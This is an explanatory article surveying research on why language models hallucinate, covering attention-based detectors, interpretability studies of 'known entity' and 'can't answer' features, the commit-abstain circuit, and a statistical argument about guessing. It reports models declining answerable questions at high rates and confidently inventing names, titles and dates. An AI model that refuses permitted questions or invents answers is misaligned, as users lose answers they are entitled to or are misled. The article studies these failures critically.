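S is the average attention per token of the prompt, which includes the source, and G is the average attention per token of the generated text. Suppose the prompt has 400 tokens and the summary so far has 20. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the prompt, S is 0.6 / 400, or 0.0015, and G is 0.4 / 20, or 0.02, so the ratio S / (S + G) is 0.07. If the prompt's share rises to 80%, the ratio becomes 0.17. Because the source is so much longer than the summary, the ratio can be low even when most of the attention goes to the source, so its change from its usual level matters more than its size.

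The smaller Llama 2 model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 1,024 ratios per token. Lookback Lens averages each ratio over a stretch of text. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then multiplies each average by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability that the text is supported.

To produce training data, Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions from supplied documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marked the unsupported passages. On 70 summaries that people also checked, its judgments agreed with theirs 97% of the time. It found no errors in 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers.

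The trained classifier gives positive weights to some attention heads and negative weights to others. For heads with negative weights, more attention to the generated text is a sign of a supported claim. Chuang and colleagues suspect that these heads keep a text consistent with itself. On summaries, a detector using only the 100 strongest positive heads scored 75.4, one using only the 100 strongest negative heads scored 74.4, and one using all heads scored 85.3. The detector therefore picks up more than a lack of attention to the source.

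These scores are AUROC values, the percent chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated passage as more suspicious than a random supported one, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing. The table compares Lookback Lens with a classifier that uses the vectors from layer 28 of Llama 2, and with an existing model trained on a large set of labelled examples to judge whether one text supports another. Lookback Lens and the layer-28 classifier were each trained on one task and tested on the other.

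| Method | Summaries, marked passages | Questions, marked passages | Summaries, 8-token windows | Questions, 8-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 85.3 | 82.0 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Layer-28 vectors | 83.6 | 84.7 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| Separate text-comparison model | 76.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 61.8 |

The scores in the first two columns are higher than the detector would get in real use, because they depend on somebody having already divided the text into supported and unsupported passages, which is most of the task. In real use the detector has to slide a window over the whole text, and its score falls to about 66. It still beats the alternatives, but it would raise many false alarms.

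### Performance on new texts and new models

Lookback Lens scored lower in later tests. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, reused Chuang and colleagues' data but made sure that no text appeared in both the training and test sets. They also scored single tokens instead of windows. Lookback Lens reached 71.9 on questions and 74.4 on summaries. In the original tests, it had scored 85 to 87 on windows when trained and tested on the same task. The set-ups differ too much to tell how much of that gap comes from overlapping texts.

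Their own detector, CHARM, treats the tokens as points in a network, with attention weights as the links, and learns to pass information along them. It scored 74.8 on questions and 75.4 on summaries, a small gain for a much more complicated method. When they trained each detector on one task and tested it on the other, Lookback Lens was better on summaries (68.6 compared with 64.1) and CHARM on questions (65.5 compared with 62.0). *AggTruth* (2025) uses a simpler method, based only on the attention from generated tokens to the supplied passage.

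Two broader evaluations are discouraging. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested several detectors built on model internals and found that none beat random guessing on data unlike their training data. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. All five scored above 0.8 on HaluEval, a popular benchmark, but below 0.7 on more natural material. Detection was worse for sources longer than 5,000 characters, which is a problem because people want summaries of long documents. Between 14% and 22% of the responses in the paper's new benchmark were too long for attention-based detection to process.

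Moving a detector to another model is harder still, because heads in the same position function differently. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios in Llama 2 and Mistral, which have the same number of layers and heads. For one hallucinated token, the correlation between heads in matching positions was 0.04, or practically none. Chuang and colleagues had moved their detector from the smaller Llama 2 model to a larger one with some success, but only after fitting a formula to translate between the two sets of heads.

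LEMON is a hallucination detector whose result doesn't depend on the order of the attention heads within a layer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested it on each of six models after training it on the other five, using summaries, answers from documents, and texts written from data. Lookback Lens averaged 51.5, which is close to chance, while the model's own token probabilities scored 59.8 and LEMON scored 69.4. LEMON added 6 to 8% to the running time in their test and can flag a hallucination while the model is still writing.

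A score of 69.4 on a model unfamiliar to the detector is progress over 51.5 and shows that such detectors can generalise to some extent. It is still too low to justify removing sentences without checking them. LEMON's test models have at most 13 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest current assistants. Like AtMan, LEMON also needs access to the model's internals.

### Changing the output or the attention

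A program can use a detector's scores to choose between passages. Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 write eight candidates for the next eight tokens, kept the one with the best Lookback Lens score, and repeated this until the text was complete. This reduced the number of summaries with hallucinations from 510 to 414 on 1,000 news articles, and raised accuracy on questions with supplied documents from 71.2% to 74.2%. The separate text-comparison model did equally well when used the same way, but it was trained on about 731,000 labelled examples, compared with 1,000 for Lookback Lens.

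More than 40% of the summaries still contained an error. The method can only choose among candidates the model produces, so if all eight contain an invented amount, the summary will too. Writing eight candidates also takes much more computation than writing one.

Chuang and colleagues suggested that changing attention directly might be faster. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*. A trained classifier identifies attention maps likely to lead to a hallucination, and the program then shifts attention weights across the heads. They report that hallucinations fell consistently across several open models, both in summaries and in answers to questions with supplied text.

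Luo, Quan and colleagues presented *ART*, a method that needs no training, at the ACL conference in July 2026. They noticed that some heads in a model's first two layers spread their attention evenly, so that the tenth token, for instance, gives a tenth of its attention to itself and to each earlier token. Other heads concentrate on neighbouring tokens. Disabling even one of these local heads damaged the answers badly, but disabling a few uniform heads made little difference. ART therefore ranks the heads in each of the two layers by how evenly they spread their attention, then replaces the attention pattern of the most uniform tenth (three heads out of 32) with the pattern of the most local ones.

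Across seven models, the average gain on five benchmarks was between 0.3 and 1.4 percentage points. The best single result was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where one Qwen model improved from 51.2% to 54.6%. Some scores fell, including Llama 2's score on common-sense questions, which dropped from 50.8% to 49.5%.

These results are weak evidence that ART prevents hallucination. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a gain of one point is ten more correct answers. Several of the benchmarks test logic or arithmetic, where wrong answers often come from faulty reasoning, and none tests summarization. Luo and colleagues also copied a third pattern, in which tokens attend mainly to certain earlier tokens, whether or not they are nearby. That raised the Qwen model's TruthfulQA score to 53.2%, which is most of the gain. Their explanation that local attention causes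 the improvement is therefore doubtful.

### When the source itself is false

All of these tools compare an answer with its source without checking the source itself. Sadi and colleagues measured what happens when the source contains a falsehood. They took 111 facts, including capitals, currencies and who wrote certain well-known books, and planted a false version of each among true but unrelated statements. For example, they might write that Sydney is the capital of Australia and then ask for the capital. Each fact appeared in six such texts of 9 or 31 lines, for a total of 666 items.

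The study compared the Pythia family of models, which uses attention, with the Mamba family, which uses a state-space mechanism instead. This mechanism carries information forward in a compact running state rather than going back to each earlier token. Both families were trained on the same text and use the same vocabulary. The table shows how often each model repeated the planted falsehood after a 31-line text. It leaves out the smallest pair of models, which often failed to use the planted line at all.

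| Approximate size of the pair (weights) | Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 94.6% | 50.8% |
| 1 billion | 97.3% | 70.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 96.4% | 29.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 95.5% | 76.3% |

Over all 666 items, the largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood 650 times and the largest Mamba model 566 times. On the 279 items whose facts both models had answered correctly without a text, Pythia gave the false answer 264 times and Mamba 210 times, so greater knowledge doesn't explain Mamba's advantage. Failure to find the line doesn't explain it either, because Mamba gave the right answer in 7 of the 8 cases where the text contained a true fact it had not known, although eight cases are very few.

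Sadi and colleagues conclude that models with attention follow the text almost regardless of what they have stored. The model families also differ in ways besides attention. None of these models has had post-training, so the result may not hold for chat assistants.

Calling Mamba the more reliable summariser would also be wrong. Each prompt began with two worked examples instructing the models to answer only from the text. By that standard, "Sydney" is the right answer, and "Canberra" is as ungrounded as "Warsaw" was in the prompt about Poland. A detector such as Lookback Lens, trained to flag departures from the text, would be unlikely to flag "Sydney".

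In the same study, Sadi and colleagues asked the largest Pythia and Mamba models 200 difficult factual questions without giving them a source text. Each model answered 3 correctly. On 182 questions, both gave a false answer. Mamba, which has no attention, thus showed no visible difference in recall from Pythia, but both models failed so many questions that the test can't rule out a small difference.

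### Answers that have no source

The prompt asking about Spektrum's editor contains no document, so a lookback ratio would compare attention to the question with attention to the answer so far. A low ratio would at most suggest that the model had drifted from the question. Like AtMan's map, it wouldn't distinguish a wrong name from the right one.

Trained detectors still find some trace of such errors in attention when there is no source. CHARM, using attention alone, scored 80.3 on questions about films that a Mistral model answered from stored knowledge. LEMON, which was trained only on texts with a source, averaged 67.7 on ten sets of answers from stored knowledge, compared with 53.8 for token probabilities. However, those sets contain only 53 to 100 answers each, and LEMON also uses token probabilities as an input.

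How much attention adds depends on the kind of error. When Frasca and colleagues gave CHARM the model's internal vectors as well as attention, its score fell from 75.4 to 70.9 on summaries and from 74.8 to 72.2 on questions with documents. They suspect that attention already carried most of the useful signal on these tasks and that the extra data led the detector to learn accidental patterns. Adding the vectors raised the score from 76.5 to 80.8 on arithmetic and from 70.4 to 77.8 on a test of gender bias, but made almost no difference on the film questions.

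A detector's warning is also easier to act on when there is a source. If the detector flags "$100m (£64m)", a reader can search the article, find that the amount isn't there and delete it from the summary. If it flagged "Freistetter", the reader would have to look up the editor elsewhere, because the prompt contains nothing to check the name against.

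## What happens inside a model that invents a paper title

When a prompt contains no document, investigators have to look for the cause of a false answer in the model's internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is famous, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it. The researchers investigated why the model answered when it could have abstained.

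### How researchers find features

The feed-forward part of a layer consists of many small units called neurons. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate Claude's feed-forward layers. This network has 30 million units, called features. Only a few features are active on any one token, and many of them respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active. If the passages are all about Texas, the feature is labelled "Texas".

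For each prompt, the researchers combine the features with the attention patterns from an ordinary run of Claude. This imitates Claude imperfectly, so they add the difference as "error nodes", which they cannot interpret. They then calculate how strongly each active feature raised or lowered later features and the score of the output token. Finally, they discard the weak links and group features with related labels to produce a graph of the steps from prompt to answer.

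The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by changing a group of features in Claude itself and checking how the answer changes. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers "Austin", and in the graph "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features before the answer is produced. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, Claude answered "Sacramento". An attention map would not have shown the step through Texas.

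### A default to decline

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the formatting of a chat. No well-known athlete has that name, and Claude continued with "Pickleball". In a chat, it instead apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

In the chat, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group that the researchers labelled "can't answer" outweighed them. The "can't answer" features are active in text where an assistant questions a premise or explains that it lacks information. They received input directly from features that are active on chat prompts in general, which suggests that the model declines by default in a chat. A group of "unknown name" features also pushed it towards declining. A general feature for first names activates this group, so the model also seems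 to treat a name as unfamiliar until something overrides that default.

Michael Jordan's name does override it. Features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "Basketball". The researchers compared four names, including that of Josh Batson, one of their own team:

| Name in the question | State of the features | Reply | Intervention and result |
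|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | "Known answer" active, "can't answer" weak or inactive | Basketball | Inhibiting "known answer" sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Batkin | "Can't answer" and "unknown name" active | Declined | Activating "known answer" produced a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Josh Batson | "Can't answer" active, "known answer" inactive | Declined to name a paper | Activating "known answer" produced a hallucination |
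| Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" weakly active, inhibiting "can't answer" | The ImageNet paper | Strongly inhibiting "known answer" eventually made the model decline |

Batson has written papers too, so Claude could have hallucinated a title for him just as easily, but it declined because his name was less familiar. Karpathy's name activated some of the same features as Jordan's, and that was apparently enough to prevent the model from declining. Because these features respond to the person rather than to his papers, they could activate even though the model could not recall a paper of his.

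Once the model had written "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", a title had to follow. Lindsey and colleagues consider a famous deep learning paper a reasonable guess. Karpathy also co-wrote a different paper about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, so a more specific association in the model's weights may have contributed to the answer.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiments support only part of it. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successful cases.

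The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph can show what attention brought to a position but not why. AtMan tests the effect of attention but shows none of the intermediate steps.

Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the features mean that the model knows what it knows. It may just be guessing from a name whether it will have an answer, and the Karpathy case fits that explanation better.

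### Familiar names in Gemma and Llama

Four months earlier, a separate team had found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that take a vector from one layer of a model and rebuild it from a small number of directions:

rebuilt vector = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors, plus a penalty for every active feature, so most activations are zero. A sparse autoencoder only describes what a vector contains at one point in the model, whereas Anthropic's tool imitates the computation in the feed-forward layers.

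The team asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between. For each feature they then computed:

separation score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

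For features that detect unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They picked the features that scored well on all four kinds of entity, and these features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, the best "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Most people would know who "Joordan" was, so the misspelling shows that the features depend on whether the model recognises a particular string of tokens.

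To test whether the features influence behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to the vector at the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

new vector = old vector + α × d

With the "unknown" feature added, the smaller Gemma chat model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" feature reduced its refusals slightly. In one case, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer about. Altering the weights so that no part of the model could write the "unknown" direction reduced refusals much more. For comparison, the team also added ten random features at the same strength. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

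These interventions were also extreme, since the added vector was about twice as long as the one it modified. The experiment therefore shows what the direction can do, but not how much it does in an ordinary chat.

Ferrando and colleagues also studied attention, which Anthropic's graphs do not explain. Geva and colleagues had described a step in which attention heads extract facts from the subject's vector. In Gemma, the heads that do this attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the "known" feature increased it. The same signal affects both whether the model declines to answer and how much it retrieves about the subject.

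The autoencoders had learned their features from Gemma before post-training, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training probably adapted an existing mechanism for recognising names to produce refusals. If so, how readily an assistant declines should depend on how its developer trained it, and later comparisons fit this. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests whether models recognise particular people, some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others always produced a confident biography. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model declined 62.9% of the factual questions in the PopQA dataset, while a Qwen model declined 1.7%. The default that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude is therefore not a general property of chat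 models.

### Uncertainty that does not reach the answer

Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma whether it was sure that it knew a player, film, city or song. It leaned towards "Yes" even for unfamiliar names. Adding the "known" feature moved the answer towards "Yes", and adding the "unknown" feature moved it towards "No", though both effects were slight for unfamiliar names. The model's answers were a poor guide to whether its internal features marked a name as known.

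A feature in an older Gemma chat model predicted errors when the model did not decline to answer. It was also active in news text about undisclosed or unknown matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Its activation before the answer began separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 73.2, where 50 is chance. That is far from reliable, but it shows that the model's activations contained some information about the coming error, even though the model still produced an answer.

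Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tried to find out why such information so often fails to stop an answer. They define a margin at the moment before the model produces its first token:

margin = score of the strongest answering token − score of the strongest abstaining token

There are 17 abstaining tokens, including "Unfortunately", "Sorry" and "Cannot". Every other token counts as answering. A positive margin means that the answering token is more likely than the abstaining one. One Qwen model produced a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question. After softmax, that makes the answering token about 26 times as likely as the abstaining one. Although the margin is measured only at the first token, its sign matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full reply in 97.6% of cases.

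The team tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. KUQ includes questions to which nobody has a definite answer, such as unsolved research problems. SQuAD 2.0 takes the dataset on which Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan and adds questions that the supplied passage doesn't answer. MuSiQue questions require combining information from several documents, and the unanswerable ones are missing one of those documents.

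The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 81.1. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in a Gemma model. The models also declined 29% of the questions they could have answered. Llama 8B's margin ranked answerable and unanswerable MuSiQue questions well, but the model declined 74% of the answerable ones because zero was the wrong threshold.

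### Which components decide

Because each layer adds to the vector, the final margin is a sum:

margin = constant + contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + …

A component here is one attention head or the feed-forward part of one layer. A positive contribution pushes the model towards answering, and a negative one towards abstaining. The sum treats the final rescaling of the vector as fixed, which is a standard simplification.

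In one case from KUQ, the question was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B answered that they could. The margin in favour of answering was +7.94, and the feed-forward part of layer 19 alone contributed +8.27. Most of the other components the team identified as important made small or negative contributions. Without the layer 19 contribution, those components together would have favoured abstaining.

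To find the important components, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. An algorithm adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The algorithm then continued with added pressure to close all the gates, and the team labelled components whose gates stayed open "commitment-promoting". In a separate continuation with pressure to open all the gates, they labelled components whose gates stayed closed "abstention-promoting". The two groups form the commit-abstain circuit, which contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

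The components that promote commitment to an answer tend to come earlier. The margin rose over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model went on to answer or abstain. It then fell sharply when the model correctly abstained, but when the model wrongly answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers before starting to fall. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push towards abstaining comes late and is often too weak to reverse the earlier push towards answering.

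The labels can mislead, because the gates respond to the difference between a component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, not to whether it pushes towards answering or abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It counts as abstention-promoting even though it pushes towards answering in both cases. Evidence for what the groups do has to come from interventions.

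The first intervention was to remove each group completely and count how many decisions changed on 1,500 questions per model:

| Removed group | Changed from abstaining to answering | Changed from answering to abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% |

Most of the difference in the first row, which seems to confirm the label, comes from two models, Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini. In the other eight models, removing the abstention-promoting group changed 9.2% of decisions in one direction and 9.5% in the other.

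The second row shows the opposite of what the name "commitment-promoting" suggests, probably because a component can also enter this group by pushing strongly towards abstaining on unanswerable questions and hardly at all on answerable ones. Removing such a component makes the model answer more. Removing the whole group also lowered the margin's AUROC by 17 points on average, compared with about 7 for the same number of random components, so these components help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

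Amplifying the groups gave clearer results. With the output of the abstention-promoting components multiplied by up to three, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but they declined 41.5% of the answerable ones instead of 32.0%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting group had the opposite effect. It reduced refusals of answerable questions to 21.0% and raised answers to unanswerable ones to 41.8%. (These baselines are for the test questions, so they differ slightly from the figures for the full set.)

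At tenfold amplification and above, the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions. But even when the team multiplied the abstention-promoting output by a thousand, the models answered 26% of the unanswerable questions. The next layer rescales its input, so a hugely amplified component outweighs everything else in that input and only its direction matters. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention-promoting directions cannot guarantee abstention by themselves. However, amplifying a component a thousandfold puts the model in a very unnatural state, so the results at moderate amplification are better evidence about normal use.

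Together, the interventions support the general claim that a model's tendency to answer can override its internal signal against answering. They give much less support to the idea that the model has two clearly distinct groups of components, one promoting an answer and the other opposing it.

### A classifier that reads the components

Adding all the contributions into one number discards information, and the multiple sclerosis case shows how. A single large positive value hid the negative ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to read the circuit's contributions separately and estimate whether the question was answerable. This is its accuracy, averaged over the ten models:

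| Dataset | Sign of the margin | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 70.7% | 92.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 70.4% | 77.4% |
| Average | 69.2% | 81.4% |

The average gain in accuracy is 12.2 points, and the share of answerable questions that the system declined fell from 0.320 to 0.127. The same kind of classifier reached only 69.4% when it used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit, so the choice of components matters. A better threshold may explain part of the accuracy gain, but not all of it, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also rose, by 8.2 points. The classifier was only about two points more accurate on average than HaMI, an existing detector that uses a model's full internal vectors.

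The gain is by far the largest on KUQ. Questions about unsolved problems or future events often sound different from ordinary factual questions, and the classifier may have partly learned to recognise that type of question. On two datasets it had not seen in training, it still beat the sign of the margin for every model, by 6.9 points on average.

On MuSiQue, the classifier let the models answer many more questions, but for seven of the ten models, a larger share of the questions they answered were unanswerable. With Llama 8B, the share of answerable questions that the system accepted rose from 22% to 83%, while the share of accepted questions that were answerable fell from 95% to 76%. Someone more worried about false answers than missing ones might prefer the old behaviour.

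Some answers that these tests count as mistakes are reasonable. The question about multiple sclerosis is labelled unanswerable, but a cautious "yes" would not be absurd. In a SQuAD 2.0 example, the passage says that many key figures of the Scottish Labour party were not returned to parliament, and the question asks whose key figures were returned. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's did not return. This corrects the question's false premise and roughly matches the passage, but the test counts it as a failure to abstain.

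Nguyen and colleagues also state that they examined unanswerable questions and did not address wrong answers to answerable ones. Spektrum had an editor in 2021 and Karpathy has written papers, so both questions are answerable. A classifier that worked perfectly in their tests would therefore let the model reply, and the model could still name the wrong editor or the wrong paper.

### False answers that resemble recall

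Wrong answers to answerable questions may be harder to detect from the inside. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model's internal state mainly reflects whether it is recalling something about the subject, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. Their example is a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama's name and Chicago often occur together in training text, so the association is real, but he was born in Honolulu. (Their example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong. He taught there.)

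Researchers tested a Llama and a Mistral model on 12,293 questions made from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", because the model had relied heavily on what it had stored about the subject. They called the other errors "unassociated". Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

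The associated errors looked much like correct answers inside the model. Corrupting the subject's vector or the final position disrupted both in similar ways, a useful check because these interventions were not used to sort the errors. Detectors that use Llama's internal states or its confidence separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 86 to 93. For associated errors, the AUROC was only 48 to 69, and the low end of that range is no better than guessing. Training the model to decline worked on 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

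Associated errors also occur mostly with well-known subjects. These errors made up 1% of answers about the least viewed subjects on Wikipedia, compared with 14% of answers about the most viewed. A warning signal that depends on an unfamiliar name would be missing where these errors are most common.

The boundary between the two kinds of error is somewhat arbitrary. The threshold is an average over correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it too. Other work finds more information about truth inside models than Cheang and colleagues' argument might suggest. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a classifier that read Llama's internal state outperformed one that used only the prompt by 24.9 points at predicting which PopQA answers were correct. The advantage was still 20.8 points without the questions Llama had declined, so most of it came from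 distinguishing right answers from wrong ones rather than detecting that the model was about to decline. For Qwen3, the paper reaches a different conclusion, but that model declined too few questions for a strong test.

The source of the signal may also depend on what the model knows. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that the signal comes mainly from the link between question and answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and from patterns in the generated answer when it does not. A measurement taken before the first token, such as the commit-abstain margin, would miss the signal from the generated answer.

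*HalluSAE* (2026) looks for features associated with particular kinds of error, and links two features in one model to answers that substitute the wrong person or thing for the right one, as happened with the Karpathy paper. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that labels given to features afterwards do not uniquely identify a mechanism. This also applies to the "known answer" label in Claude, because a feature that is active when answers are known may represent familiarity, fame or something nobody has thought of.

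### A conjecture about the editor

These findings suggest a possible reason ChatGPT named Florian Freistetter as Spektrum's editor. Spektrum der Wissenschaft is a well-known magazine, so its name could have activated features like those for Jordan and Karpathy and suppressed a refusal. The model would then have answered based on the probable link between the magazine and Freistetter's name. Cheang and colleagues would class this as an associated error, and a detector that relies on the model's internal state might well have missed it.

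This is a conjecture, because nobody inspected the model that gave the answer. The 2023 version of ChatGPT may not have had a default of declining to answer, in which case a familiar name had nothing to suppress.

A journalist could have tested part of the idea by asking ChatGPT for the editors of several invented magazines. Declining those questions but naming editors for real magazines, right or wrong, would have been consistent with the idea. If ChatGPT had named editors for the invented magazines too, its false answer could have been explained without familiarity. A more direct test requires an open model that makes the same kind of mistake. Researchers could suppress its features for familiar names and see whether it declines to name an editor, as Claude eventually declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

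## Why a model invents a birthday it never learned

Adam Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI whose birthday falls in autumn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. They also asked three chat models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each model invented a title and gave the wrong year.

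The model gave three different dates, which look like arbitrary guesses, although the prompt had explicitly invited it to abstain. Experiments on a model's features can show how it comes to answer such a question, but not why training produces a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces the guesses, and that tests that give no credit for abstaining discourage developers from removing them in later training. A revised version of the argument appeared in Nature in April 2026.

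The pretraining half is a mathematical argument that a model which fits its training text well will generate false claims even if the text contains none. This needs a proof because some language models never make false claims, such as a program that always outputs "I don't know" or one that copies a random document from an error-free collection. But both predict text poorly, and pretraining rewards accurate prediction.

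### From generating answers to classifying them

The argument links generating an answer to the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Each plausible response belongs to either V, the set of valid responses, or E, the set of errors. For a birthday in a fixed format, ignoring leap years, E contains the 364 wrong dates. V contains the right date and, in the full version of the argument, "I don't know".

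In the "is it valid?" problem, a program must label each response as valid or an error. Half of the test examples come from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume has no errors. The other half are errors picked at random with equal probability.

Any language model can serve as such a classifier, because it gives every response a probability. The rule is to label a response valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to label it an error otherwise. For a birthday, the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. Theorem 1 of the Nature paper then relates the two tasks:

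err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The model's error rate is at least twice its misclassification rate, minus two corrections that are often small. The table gives one example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| err_iiv | Share of test examples that the rule labels wrongly | 0.10 |
| \|V\| / \|E\| | Number of valid responses divided by number of errors | 1/364, or 0.003 |
| δ | Gap between how often the model generates responses above the threshold and how often the training text contains them | 0.02 |
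| err | Probability that the model generates an error | At least 0.177 |

A model that misclassifies 10% of the examples therefore generates errors at least about 17.7% of the time (0.20 − 0.003 − 0.02). If "I don't know" counts as a second valid response, the minimum falls to 17.5%. With a misclassification rate of 1% and the same δ, the lower bound would be negative and therefore uninformative.

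### Why the bound holds

The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the rule labels every response valid, so it is wrong only on the errors. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The model therefore generates these errors at least twice as often as the rule mislabels them in the test.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid responses to which the model assigns low probability. Training text makes up half of the test, so doubling the rate of these mistakes gives the share of training text below the threshold. The share of the model's own responses below the threshold differs from this by at most δ. Valid responses make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output in this region, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors. Adding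 the bounds for the two regions gives the theorem.

An example shows what the theorem rules out. Suppose where the training text mentions one person's birthday, it gives the date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. The table applies the formula to four models.

| What the model does | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains 10% of the time, otherwise picks a date at random | 90% | 0% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
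| Always abstains | 90% | 90% | None | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 100% | 100% | None | 100% |
| Abstains 10% of the time, otherwise gives the right date | 0% | 0% | None | 0% |

The model that always abstains avoids errors, but its δ is 90% because abstentions are far less frequent in the training text. The first model matches the text's rate of abstention and still makes errors almost 90% of the time. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem. Those examples reflect what their writers knew, and a model that imitates the writers will abstain about as often as they did, even on questions it is less able to answer.

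### Why pretraining keeps δ small

δ measures calibration in a weak sense. Suppose that responses above the threshold make up 60% of the training text, but the model generates them 70% of the time. Lowering all their probabilities by the same small factor and raising the others to compensate would reduce the pretraining penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that the penalty initially changes at a rate of exactly δ, here 0.1. If training can make that adjustment, it will tend to continue until δ is close to zero.

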